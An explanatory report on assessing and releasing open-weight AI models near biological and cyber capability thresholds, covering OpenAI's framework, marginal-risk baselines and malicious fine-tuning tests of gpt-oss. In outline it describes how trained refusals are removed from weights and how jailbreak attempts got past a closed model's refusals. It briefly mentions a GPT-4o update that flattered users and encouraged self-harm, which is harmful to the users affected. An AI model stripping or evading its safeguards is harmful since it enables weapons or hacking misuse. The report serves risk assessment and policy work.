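# Open-weight AI models near dangerous capability thresholds: assessment, release decisions and control of spread

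## What open weights change, and what a dangerous capability threshold is

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be downloaded by anyone. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and pass it on. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and Meta, Google and OpenAI publish others. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and users can only send them requests.

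The difference matters more as models get better at hacking and biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to new closed models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. When an open-weight model reaches the same level, most of those safeguards will not work on it, and nobody will be able to recall it.

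### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model takes in text as numbers, combines them with its weights in a long chain of arithmetic, and predicts the next piece of text. Training means adjusting the weights until the predictions are good, and it is expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Yet the trained model has only about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes, small enough to fit on one data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

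People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Strictly, an open-source release includes the training code and data under a permissive licence. Meta releases its Llama models without the training code or a permissive licence, so Bengio and colleagues class them as open-weight only.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, which for leading models is hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and someone else can fine-tune the same model for fraud.

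Refusals also come from training. After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, so developers train it further to decline requests for, say, help with a weapon. The refusals are then stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the weights can remove them. A RAND team that tested several open-weight models found the removal "pretty trivial and low-cost", its leader, Steph Guerra, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such altered models, a search for one common label for them returns more than 8,000 entries, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That figure counts files and doesn't show how many people use them or for what. But someone who wants to misuse a model can find one that has already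 been altered, without knowing how to remove the refusals.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, including refusals. They think developers can realistically aim to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

### What a developer gives up on release

The developer of a hosted model has several controls, and publishing the weights removes or weakens every one of them.

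| Control | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Hold unless a user finds a way round them | Come with the model, but users can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's servers | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can see misuse and investigate it | The developer cannot see use on private machines |
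| Customer checks and account bans | The developer decides who gets in | There are no accounts to check or ban |
| Restricted access to risky abilities | Only vetted customers get them | Everyone gets them |
| Repairs | One update reaches every user | Users may ignore the update |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies go on working |

Developers layer these controls because each one sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a closed model with very strong hacking ability, refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. About one attempt in twelve got past the refusals. OpenAI backs them up with classifiers that look for abuse, stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky, and staff who investigate afterwards. An open-weight release keeps only the refusals, which users can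 remove.

Developers now rely on restricting access to their most dangerous products, which is impossible when anyone can download the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Monitoring also lets developers discover that misuse is happening. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed in 2026 that people had used its model in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reported that the company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably wouldn't have known about the misuse. Guerra points out that closed models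 are not tamper-proof either, and that planners should assume someone will get round any single safeguard.

The starkest loss from releasing weights is the ability to withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a model, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual misusers, but a determined one needs only a single copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that attackers could retrain them for harm and that it would be unable to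 add protections or revoke access.

So nearly everything a developer does to address the risks of an open-weight model has to happen before release, which makes the tests very important.

### What openness is good for

The case for publishing weights is strong for most models. A clinic or law firm can use a capable model while keeping sensitive records on its own machines. OpenAI expects this to matter in global health, where privacy and cost often rule out hosted services. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came close to its best closed model of the time on a test of realistic medical conversations. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves.

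Researchers, including those who work on safety, also benefit because they can examine the model's internals, while a hosted service would show them only its answers. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open-weight models also add competition. They tend to be cheaper, and customers who hold the weights can keep using the model if the supplier raises its prices or changes its policies.

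Defence against hacking is the most disputed benefit of open weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly on the grounds that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. That same summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. The Hugging Face case shows that the defensive benefit is real, but not that it outweighs the help to attackers, who get the same files.

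Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open weights may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. But it is hard to say how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous.

### Two thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government says stronger precautions are needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets some of the most explicit thresholds. It covers "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields. Two of the fields, biology (together with chemistry) and cybersecurity, bear directly on misuse.

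In biology, a model is High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Each term narrows the definition. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a science student would count. "Known" leaves out new agents, which belong to the Critical level. And the help must be meaningful in comparison with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. That fixed date keeps the standard from drifting: a new model does not become harmless merely because last year's model was nearly as good. (What a release adds to the models already available, its marginal risk, is a separate question.)

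OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model could do this by automating entire attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in practice.

The biology definition concerns what a person can do with the model's help, while the cybersecurity definition mostly concerns what the model can do by itself. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised the cybersecurity definition as vague and rightly objected to the word "automating", because a model might make human hackers far more effective, and so be frightening, well before it automated anything. The same commentary expressed fairly little concern about misuse of hosted models, because a developer would probably notice small abuses and withdraw the model before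 large ones occurred. That reassurance does not extend to open weights, which the developer cannot withdraw once others have downloaded them.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences for hosted and open-weight models. OpenAI commits to deploying a model rated High only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Its framework gives three examples of what safeguards against malicious users might establish: that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A developer can argue any of these for a hosted model. For a downloadable model, the developer cannot argue the second or third, and the first is very hard to sustain. A High rating is therefore mainly a requirement to build protections for a hosted model, but it is close to a reason not to publish an open-weight one.

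Closed models have already passed this level in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical in September. The definitions may soon change, because OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

### Why a test score is only a proxy

Nobody can test directly whether a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help. According to Guerra, an attacker who had a model's answer would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, then turn it into a weapon and release it. Testers examine parts of this process, and she calls the results snapshots.

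OpenAI's procedure allows for this gap. Its automated tests measure what it calls proxies, and it sets an "indicative" score for each test in advance. A model that reaches the score may have reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and concludes that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that they need to study it further. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

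The gpt-oss tests show why a single score is not enough to judge whether a model is dangerous. Every model that OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, but all of them scored below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Someone who saw only the first result could easily have called gpt-oss-120b dangerous. After considering these and other results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed it below the High threshold.

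Models' hacking scores have risen faster than their risk ratings. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve hidden text. A successor scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI still did not treat the successor as High, but it began to plan as if each new model could be High.

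A test score can overstate a model's ability. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. Before rating the model Critical, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts direct the model at a well-defended browser and operating system. Scores can also be too low, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, and calls for tests to include fine-tuning when it plans to release the weights.

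A model is near-threshold when the available tests, which can err in either direction, cannot clearly place it above or below a threshold. A developer who is unsure about a hosted model can treat it as having crossed the threshold, add protections, and relax them later, but a developer who releases the weights cannot reverse that decision.

### The signalling problem

Suppose that testers conclude that a downloadable model is close to dangerous. Should they say so in public?

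If testers announce that a released model has a dangerous capability, defenders can speed up their repairs, companies that use the model can take precautions, and the public can judge whether the release was wise. But misusers also learn which model to save, and have a reason to save it before a hosting site removes it. If the testers keep quiet, they avoid alerting misusers but leave everyone else uninformed.

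Closed models hardly pose this dilemma. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It gave transparency as its reason in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders learned that a powerful model existed but could not obtain it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August 2026. Anthropic tested the model and publicly argued that it had crossed an important threshold in hacking. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, and that fairly simple techniques bypassed its safeguards. The warning was valuable to people responsible for browsers, but it could also lead people looking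 for a hacking tool to the model. Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, people inclined to doubt the warning had an easy reason to do so.

It is hard to say how much harm such a statement does. Skilled attackers can run their own tests, and developers advertise their models' abilities anyway. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot published the hacking score of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, before releasing the weights, to show that it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. Less skilled people probably learn the most from a public warning, since they could not have made the comparison themselves, and they are the people the High threshold in biology is about. A warning can change the release decision only if it comes before release; after that, it can only change what people do with copies they already have or can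 easily get. Testers can also report privately or publish a verdict without the details, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact its own results for safety, but each of these options leaves somebody less informed.

Developers and governments dealing with such models therefore face three questions. How can they assess how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability, when every test measures the danger only indirectly and anyone may later retrain the model? What should they do, and whom should they tell, when the answer is unclear? Once the weights are out, how can they track the model's spread, and what can still limit it?

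## Setting a threshold and deciding when a model may be over it

Whether a model looks dangerous depends a good deal on what it is compared with. Absolute risk is the total risk in a world that has the model. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to some baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion before anyone tests the model.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several baselines: how well people do the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. OpenAI's biology threshold uses an earlier date, comparing a model with the tools of 2021.

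Developers have good reason to prefer marginal risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide the data for estimating total risk, while two models can be compared on the same test. Marginal risk also excludes help that a search engine already provides. If an open-weight model only repeats what is cheap and easy to find elsewhere, withholding it protects nobody. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but says the increase should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

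### How a moving baseline hides rising risk

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two baselines that developers often conflate. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by counting only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as more dangerous models are released.

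To see why this matters, suppose that the chance of a mass-casualty attack in any year is 1% without AI, and that a government has decided it must stay below 2%. Developers, however, follow a rule that lets them publish any open-weight model that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the risk from models already released.

| Release (invented) | Added risk | Yearly chance of an attack | Passes the marginal rule? | Below the fixed 2% line? |
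|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1.00% | – | Yes |
| Model A | 0.20 points | 1.20% | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | 0.20 points | 1.40% | Yes | Yes |
| Model C | 0.25 points | 1.65% | Yes | Yes |
| Model D | 0.20 points | 1.85% | Yes | Yes |
| Model E | 0.25 points | 2.10% | Yes | No |
| Model F | 0.20 points | 2.30% | Yes | No |

Every developer followed the rule, yet the risk more than doubled. Model E crosses the threshold, but its developer can fairly say that it added no more risk than Model C did. Model F's developer has an even stronger defence, because Model E had already crossed the threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about successive open-weight releases.

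Company policies already have this problem. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that considered risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protections. It promises to do this only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, to say so publicly, and to stay more protective than the other developer. An open-weight model over the threshold would almost automatically count as lacking comparable protections, because anyone can remove its safeguards. If one company published such a model's weights, other companies could therefore weaken the protections on their closed models.

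A second open-weight model of equal ability adds less risk than the first, because it does not double the number of people who want to build a weapon, and most of them could have used the first model. It still adds some risk. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents increase with the number of users, and that people can combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone. Critics of marginal-risk reasoning sometimes overstate their case. *Marginal risk is BS* imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and objects to excusing it because others are taking similar risks. A second such laboratory would nearly double the danger because each can leak independently, so the analogy exaggerates the risk added by a second model.

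For open weights, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) rejects any comparison with a developer's earlier open-weight releases as a "slippery slope". That seems right for setting the threshold, because a fixed baseline shows how much total risk has changed. Marginal risk measures how much good it would do to hold back a particular model, and a developer who reports only that figure leaves out total risk, which the public has more reason to care about. Outsiders seldom get either figure in a usable form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could check.

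### A lower line for open weights

The most detailed proposal for open-weight thresholds is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It uses red lines, which are outcomes the developer treats as unacceptable, such as a model enabling a biological attack, and yellow lines, which are early-warning indicators set before the red lines. The framework takes both kinds of line from a companion document for AI models in general, and discusses how much margin to leave before them when the weights are public.

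They judge a model on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, under what rules, and who can see what they do with it.
- Threat source: who or what could cause the harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do, and above all whether it can do the step on which an attack usually fails.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

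Environment, source and capability together determine how much risk a release creates. A model crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge these three factors and society's capacity to absorb risk together, rather than set a separate test for each.

They argue that an open-weight model should count as over the line at a score that would be acceptable for a hosted one, because the same score means more risk when a model can be downloaded. Monitoring and account bans prevent some of the harm that a hosted model with a given score on a hacking test could cause. A downloadable model with the same score becomes available to everyone at once, and users who could not remove its refusals themselves can run a version from which a professional team has removed them.

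The conclusion follows, although the framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be. Tse and colleagues want testers to measure the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning. If testers have done that, lowering the threshold again to allow for fine-tuning would count the same risk twice. They should lower it for what testing cannot capture, mainly the absence of monitoring and the much wider range of users.

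Tse and colleagues say that a model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, depending on how resilient each society is. Resilience is hard to apply to release decisions because a developer cannot publish weights only in countries with good hospitals and well-maintained computer networks. If resilience matters, a worldwide release should have to meet the standard of the places least able to cope. Tse and colleagues also allow that thresholds could rise over time if open models help defenders enough, which is reasonable as long as somebody measures the improvement before raising them.

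### What the framework prescribes for unclear cases

After the assessment, a model goes into one of three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk remains acceptable even for versions others have modified. They suspend the release of a red-zone model. Most unclear cases belong in the yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions.

For a closed model, the companion framework's yellow-zone precautions are customer checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of use. These all depend on the model being hosted, so Tse and colleagues replace them with limits on access before the weights are released. A developer can open the model to vetted researchers and outside auditors, offer controlled downloads to approved users, or run it as a hosted service while deciding about the weights. Tse and colleagues consider the choice of access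 channel a more useful question than whether to release at all. Any estimate of the remaining risk should also have a wider margin of error than for a hosted model, because nobody knows how long trained-in safeguards will last.

For the same reason, the mitigation chapter favours acting earlier, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Users cannot restore an ability that the model never had. The chapter recommends several layers of protection, because filtering is still likely to fail in some cases, for example when a user supplies the missing information in a document. Developers should also retest after any material change to the training data, the training method, the tools the model can use or how they release it.

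Staged release delays public access to a near-threshold model, but the framework does not say what evidence should end the delay. Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as a good example, since vetted security partners received it before the weights became public. Anthropic then argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed an important threshold in hacking, so the staging evidently did not settle whether it had.

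The other gap allows baseline drift to return. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases add up, but they also scale the amount of testing to the closed frontier, so releases well below it need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry. Distance from the frontier is a poor guide to danger once frontier models are themselves dangerous. Suppose that by December 2026 an open-weight model had caught up with the closed model that OpenAI first treated as High in hacking that February. It would be well behind the frontier but still over the High threshold.

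### "Cannot rule it out"

When test results are unclear, developers of closed models have found it practical to treat a model as if it were over the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use weapons of mass destruction. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so it switched them on while it went on testing. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

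This rule reverses the burden of proof, so a developer must show that a model is safe before leaving the protections off. Protecting a model that is actually below the threshold does fairly little harm. It uses some extra computing, and the filters block some legitimate questions about biology. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

None of these safeguards transfers to open weights. Anthropic's filters, misuse checks, quick repairs and exemptions for vetted customers work only while the model stays on servers that the company or its partners control. The remaining safeguards protected the weights from theft, which serves no purpose when a developer is about to release them.

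For open weights, then, the only precaution of comparable strength is not to publish. A strict "cannot rule it out" standard would mean withholding every model that testers were unsure about, which may soon include nearly all of the strong ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it warned that clear answers about the next threshold might soon be impossible.

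### Showing that a model is far below the line

Most developers are not in this position. A small company whose model is years behind the best ones should not have to run expensive trials to prove it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a policy for such companies, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Under this policy, a developer runs cheap, standard tests and treats the model as safe to release, at least with respect to catastrophic risks, if it meets three conditions. The model must score below the best models of early 2024 on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must score far below both those models and human experts on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. It must also not have been specially trained on chemical or biological data.

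The template leaves the exact scores blank but gives reference points. On one test of laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%, so a developer would pick a number well below these. A model that fails to meet even one condition gets a much fuller evaluation, in which testers try as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as a malicious person with the weights would, including by fine-tuning. If they still cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the developer adds protections or stops. The developer also forecasts when its future models will reach the limits, so that the fuller tests don't come as a surprise.

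The fixed date is the template's best feature, because the standard does not loosen as other developers release stronger models. But the fixed date also limits who can use the template. DeepSeek's R1 performed comparably to o1 on several tests in January 2025, and leading open-weight models have improved a great deal since, so they would fail the cheap tests. The tests work well for weaker models, provided that developers allow for later fine-tuning by leaving a wide margin or by also testing a fine-tuned version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

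### A worked decision

If a model fails the cheap tests and gives an unclear result on the expensive ones, its developer has to choose between publishing it and waiting. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate what that choice depends on.

Testers put the chance that the model is over the threshold at 10%. If it is, publishing the weights will cause $10 billion of net harm over two years. Another month of testing would give a clear answer and would cost $100 million in lost benefits. There is a 60% chance that another developer is about to publish an equally capable open-weight model, in which case holding this one back would not prevent any harm.

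Write *p* for the chance that the model is over the threshold, *H* for the harm if it is, *q* for the chance of an equal model and *C* for the cost of the month. Waiting makes sense when

*p* × *H* × (1 − *q*) > *C*.

Here the left side is 10% × $10 billion × 40%, or $400 million. That is four times the cost of the delay, so the developer should wait. Changing the inputs changes the answer:

| Change to the invented example | Expected harm avoided by waiting | Cost of the month | Better choice |
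|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $400 million | $100 million | Wait |
| Chance of being over the threshold is 1% | $40 million | $100 million | Publish |
| Harm is $1 billion | $40 million | $100 million | Publish |
| Chance of an equal model is 95% | $50 million | $100 million | Publish |
| The month costs $500 million | $400 million | $500 million | Publish |
| Chance of being over is 1%, but harm is $100 billion | $400 million | $100 million | Wait |

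The result also depends on how much the testers can learn. If a month of testing would catch only one dangerous model in four, waiting avoids $100 million of expected harm and breaks even.

Irreversibility matters because a developer that releases a model by mistake may be unable to stop the harm. Spread evenly over two years, $10 billion of harm is about $417 million a month. The developer of a hosted model could release it now, continue testing, and withdraw it after a month if the tests went badly. It would risk a 10% chance of one month's harm, or about $42 million, which is less than the $100 million that a delay would cost, so it should release. The developer of the open-weight model faces the same odds and the same monthly harm but cannot stop the harm after the first month, so it should wait. It could still publish the model a month later.

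This argument no longer applies once the testers have tried everything useful. Suppose they still put the chance of harm at 10%, and the developer must choose between publishing and never publishing. If the model is harmless, publishing it would bring benefits of $100 million a month for two years, or $2.4 billion. A 10% chance of $10 billion in harm comes to $1 billion, while a 90% chance of losing $2.4 billion in benefits comes to about $2.2 billion, so on these numbers the developer publishes. (The chance of an equal model doesn't affect the choice, because that model would bring the same harm and the same benefits.) Above a probability of harm of about 19%, the developer would not publish. People who would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they buy insurance, would set that limit lower.

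Real estimates of the harm are rough and can be very large. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of that comes from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance about three times as high, or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If we use the low figure in the example above, even a 1% chance of being over the threshold makes the expected harm avoided by waiting a month about eight times the cost of the wait.

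Yet Greenblatt thinks that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep far more powerful AI under control. Greenblatt puts the chance of AI taking over at 30%, which can make the estimated benefit of that research very large. Someone who doubts the danger or the value of the research would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths. Greenblatt declines to campaign for or against release, but wants developers to test properly and filter out virology data.

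### Objections to waiting

Supporters of open weights argue that delay hurts defenders. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told staff in a memo that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. In the worked example, this harm counts against a month's delay, and it changes the answer if it is large enough. But developers can reduce it by giving defenders early access, which covers many of the people who maintain widely used software, though not every small hospital or volunteer programmer. Attackers also have an advantage when everyone gets a tool on the same day because, as Zhang notes, they need only one weakness that works, while defenders have to guard against all of them. The objection to delay is weaker in biology, where new vaccines and controls on DNA orders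 take far longer than a software repair.

The argument that one company's restraint achieves little depends on *q* being high, and companies that might release the model themselves have an interest in believing that it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If five developers each publish because they think a rival is 95% likely to do so, their predictions all come true. This excuse is weakest for the developer of the most capable open-weight model, since no equivalent is openly available yet.

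Holding back a model that may be dangerous can be worthwhile even if a rival is certain to release an equal one. If the rival's model would appear three months later, holding back a dangerous model avoids three months of harm, or $1.25 billion in the example. At a 10% chance of danger, the expected benefit is $125 million, still slightly more than the cost of the delay.

The value of those months depends on how people use them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to permanently prevent a dangerous capability from spreading is a mistake. The most advanced models cost more every year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls on that ability would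 have to cover more and more people and would become less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where control took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy, and was enforceable to some extent only because the weapons need enriched uranium.

Toner calls the time between the first closed model with an ability and the wide availability of that ability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use it to train the operators of power grids and water systems, build better defensive software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and watch for outbreaks. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed reducing the harm from whatever spread of AI occurs, as a complement to limiting that spread.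 Toner's argument justifies delay even when further tests would teach nothing, because defenders can use the time to prepare. She supports limited efforts to slow the spread for this purpose, but admits that the buffer may be too short and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* draws a more relaxed conclusion from a gap of about six months. It expects governments to do little before a disaster and a lot after a small one, so it advises people worried about AI to leave the response to governments and civil society and save their own political effort for causes where there is no alternative. It expects a small disaster to come first because most attempts at bioterrorism kill nobody, and AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. This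 is plausible for hacking, since attacks happen every day and a rise would be hard to miss. But attempts at biological attack are so rare that the small warning might never come, which Astral Codex Ten concedes is the strongest objection. The plan also has a flaw specific to open weights, because a ban passed after the first disaster would leave the model that caused it on thousands of machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is right that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

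Adaptation also makes it easier to warn people without advertising a particular model. Once a developer announces that a closed model has passed a threshold, defenders can assume that open-weight models will follow, and can start preparing without knowing which ones.

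## Experiments that fine-tune a model for harm before release

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested a near-final version on a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy not to refuse, and the copy scored 62.5%, about three times the level of human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores.

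The first score describes what an ordinary user gets from the released model, while the second is closer to what an attacker gets. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated harm from how often their models refused unsafe requests. But an attacker would remove the refusals first, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that weights are safe to publish.

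OpenAI's alternative was malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model for harmful tasks before release and tests the result. The first step is to produce a helpful-only version that no longer refuses requests. With gpt-oss, this step cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test. OpenAI then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. It kept the altered weights private and published only an outline of the training to avoid giving attackers instructions.

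### The assumed attacker

A worst case depends on who the attacker is. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker able to do that would have little need of the release. OpenAI simulated the assumed attacker using its own best training methods.

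This attacker is far stronger than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology. Some of the training material took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. Wallace and colleagues say this helps them estimate the most help a novice could get. But a novice can download a model that someone more skilled has already altered, which narrows the gap between the two.

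The assumption is less generous at the top end. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. So the imagined attacker is limited more by know-how, data and money for failed attempts than by chips. METR, which reviewed the experiments for OpenAI, describes a case the experiments leave out. A biology start-up with more resources could retrain the model heavily for honest reasons and publish the new weights, and other people could build on those, so misuse would not require anyone to be both malicious and rich.

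### The biology tests

OpenAI used four sets of questions:

- Long-form questions ask for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts score about 20%.
- Tacit-knowledge questions are multiple choice, and cover things that people in a field know but seldom write down.
- ProtocolQA gives a published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted, describes what went wrong, and asks for the fix.
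- TroubleshootingBench poses the same kind of problem using 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not available online.

For comparison, OpenAI tested three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested a helpful-only version of o3, its own closed model, which it had judged below High. The scores below are percentages from Wallace and colleagues, with expert scores partly from OpenAI's model card.

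| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with its refusals | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, web browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
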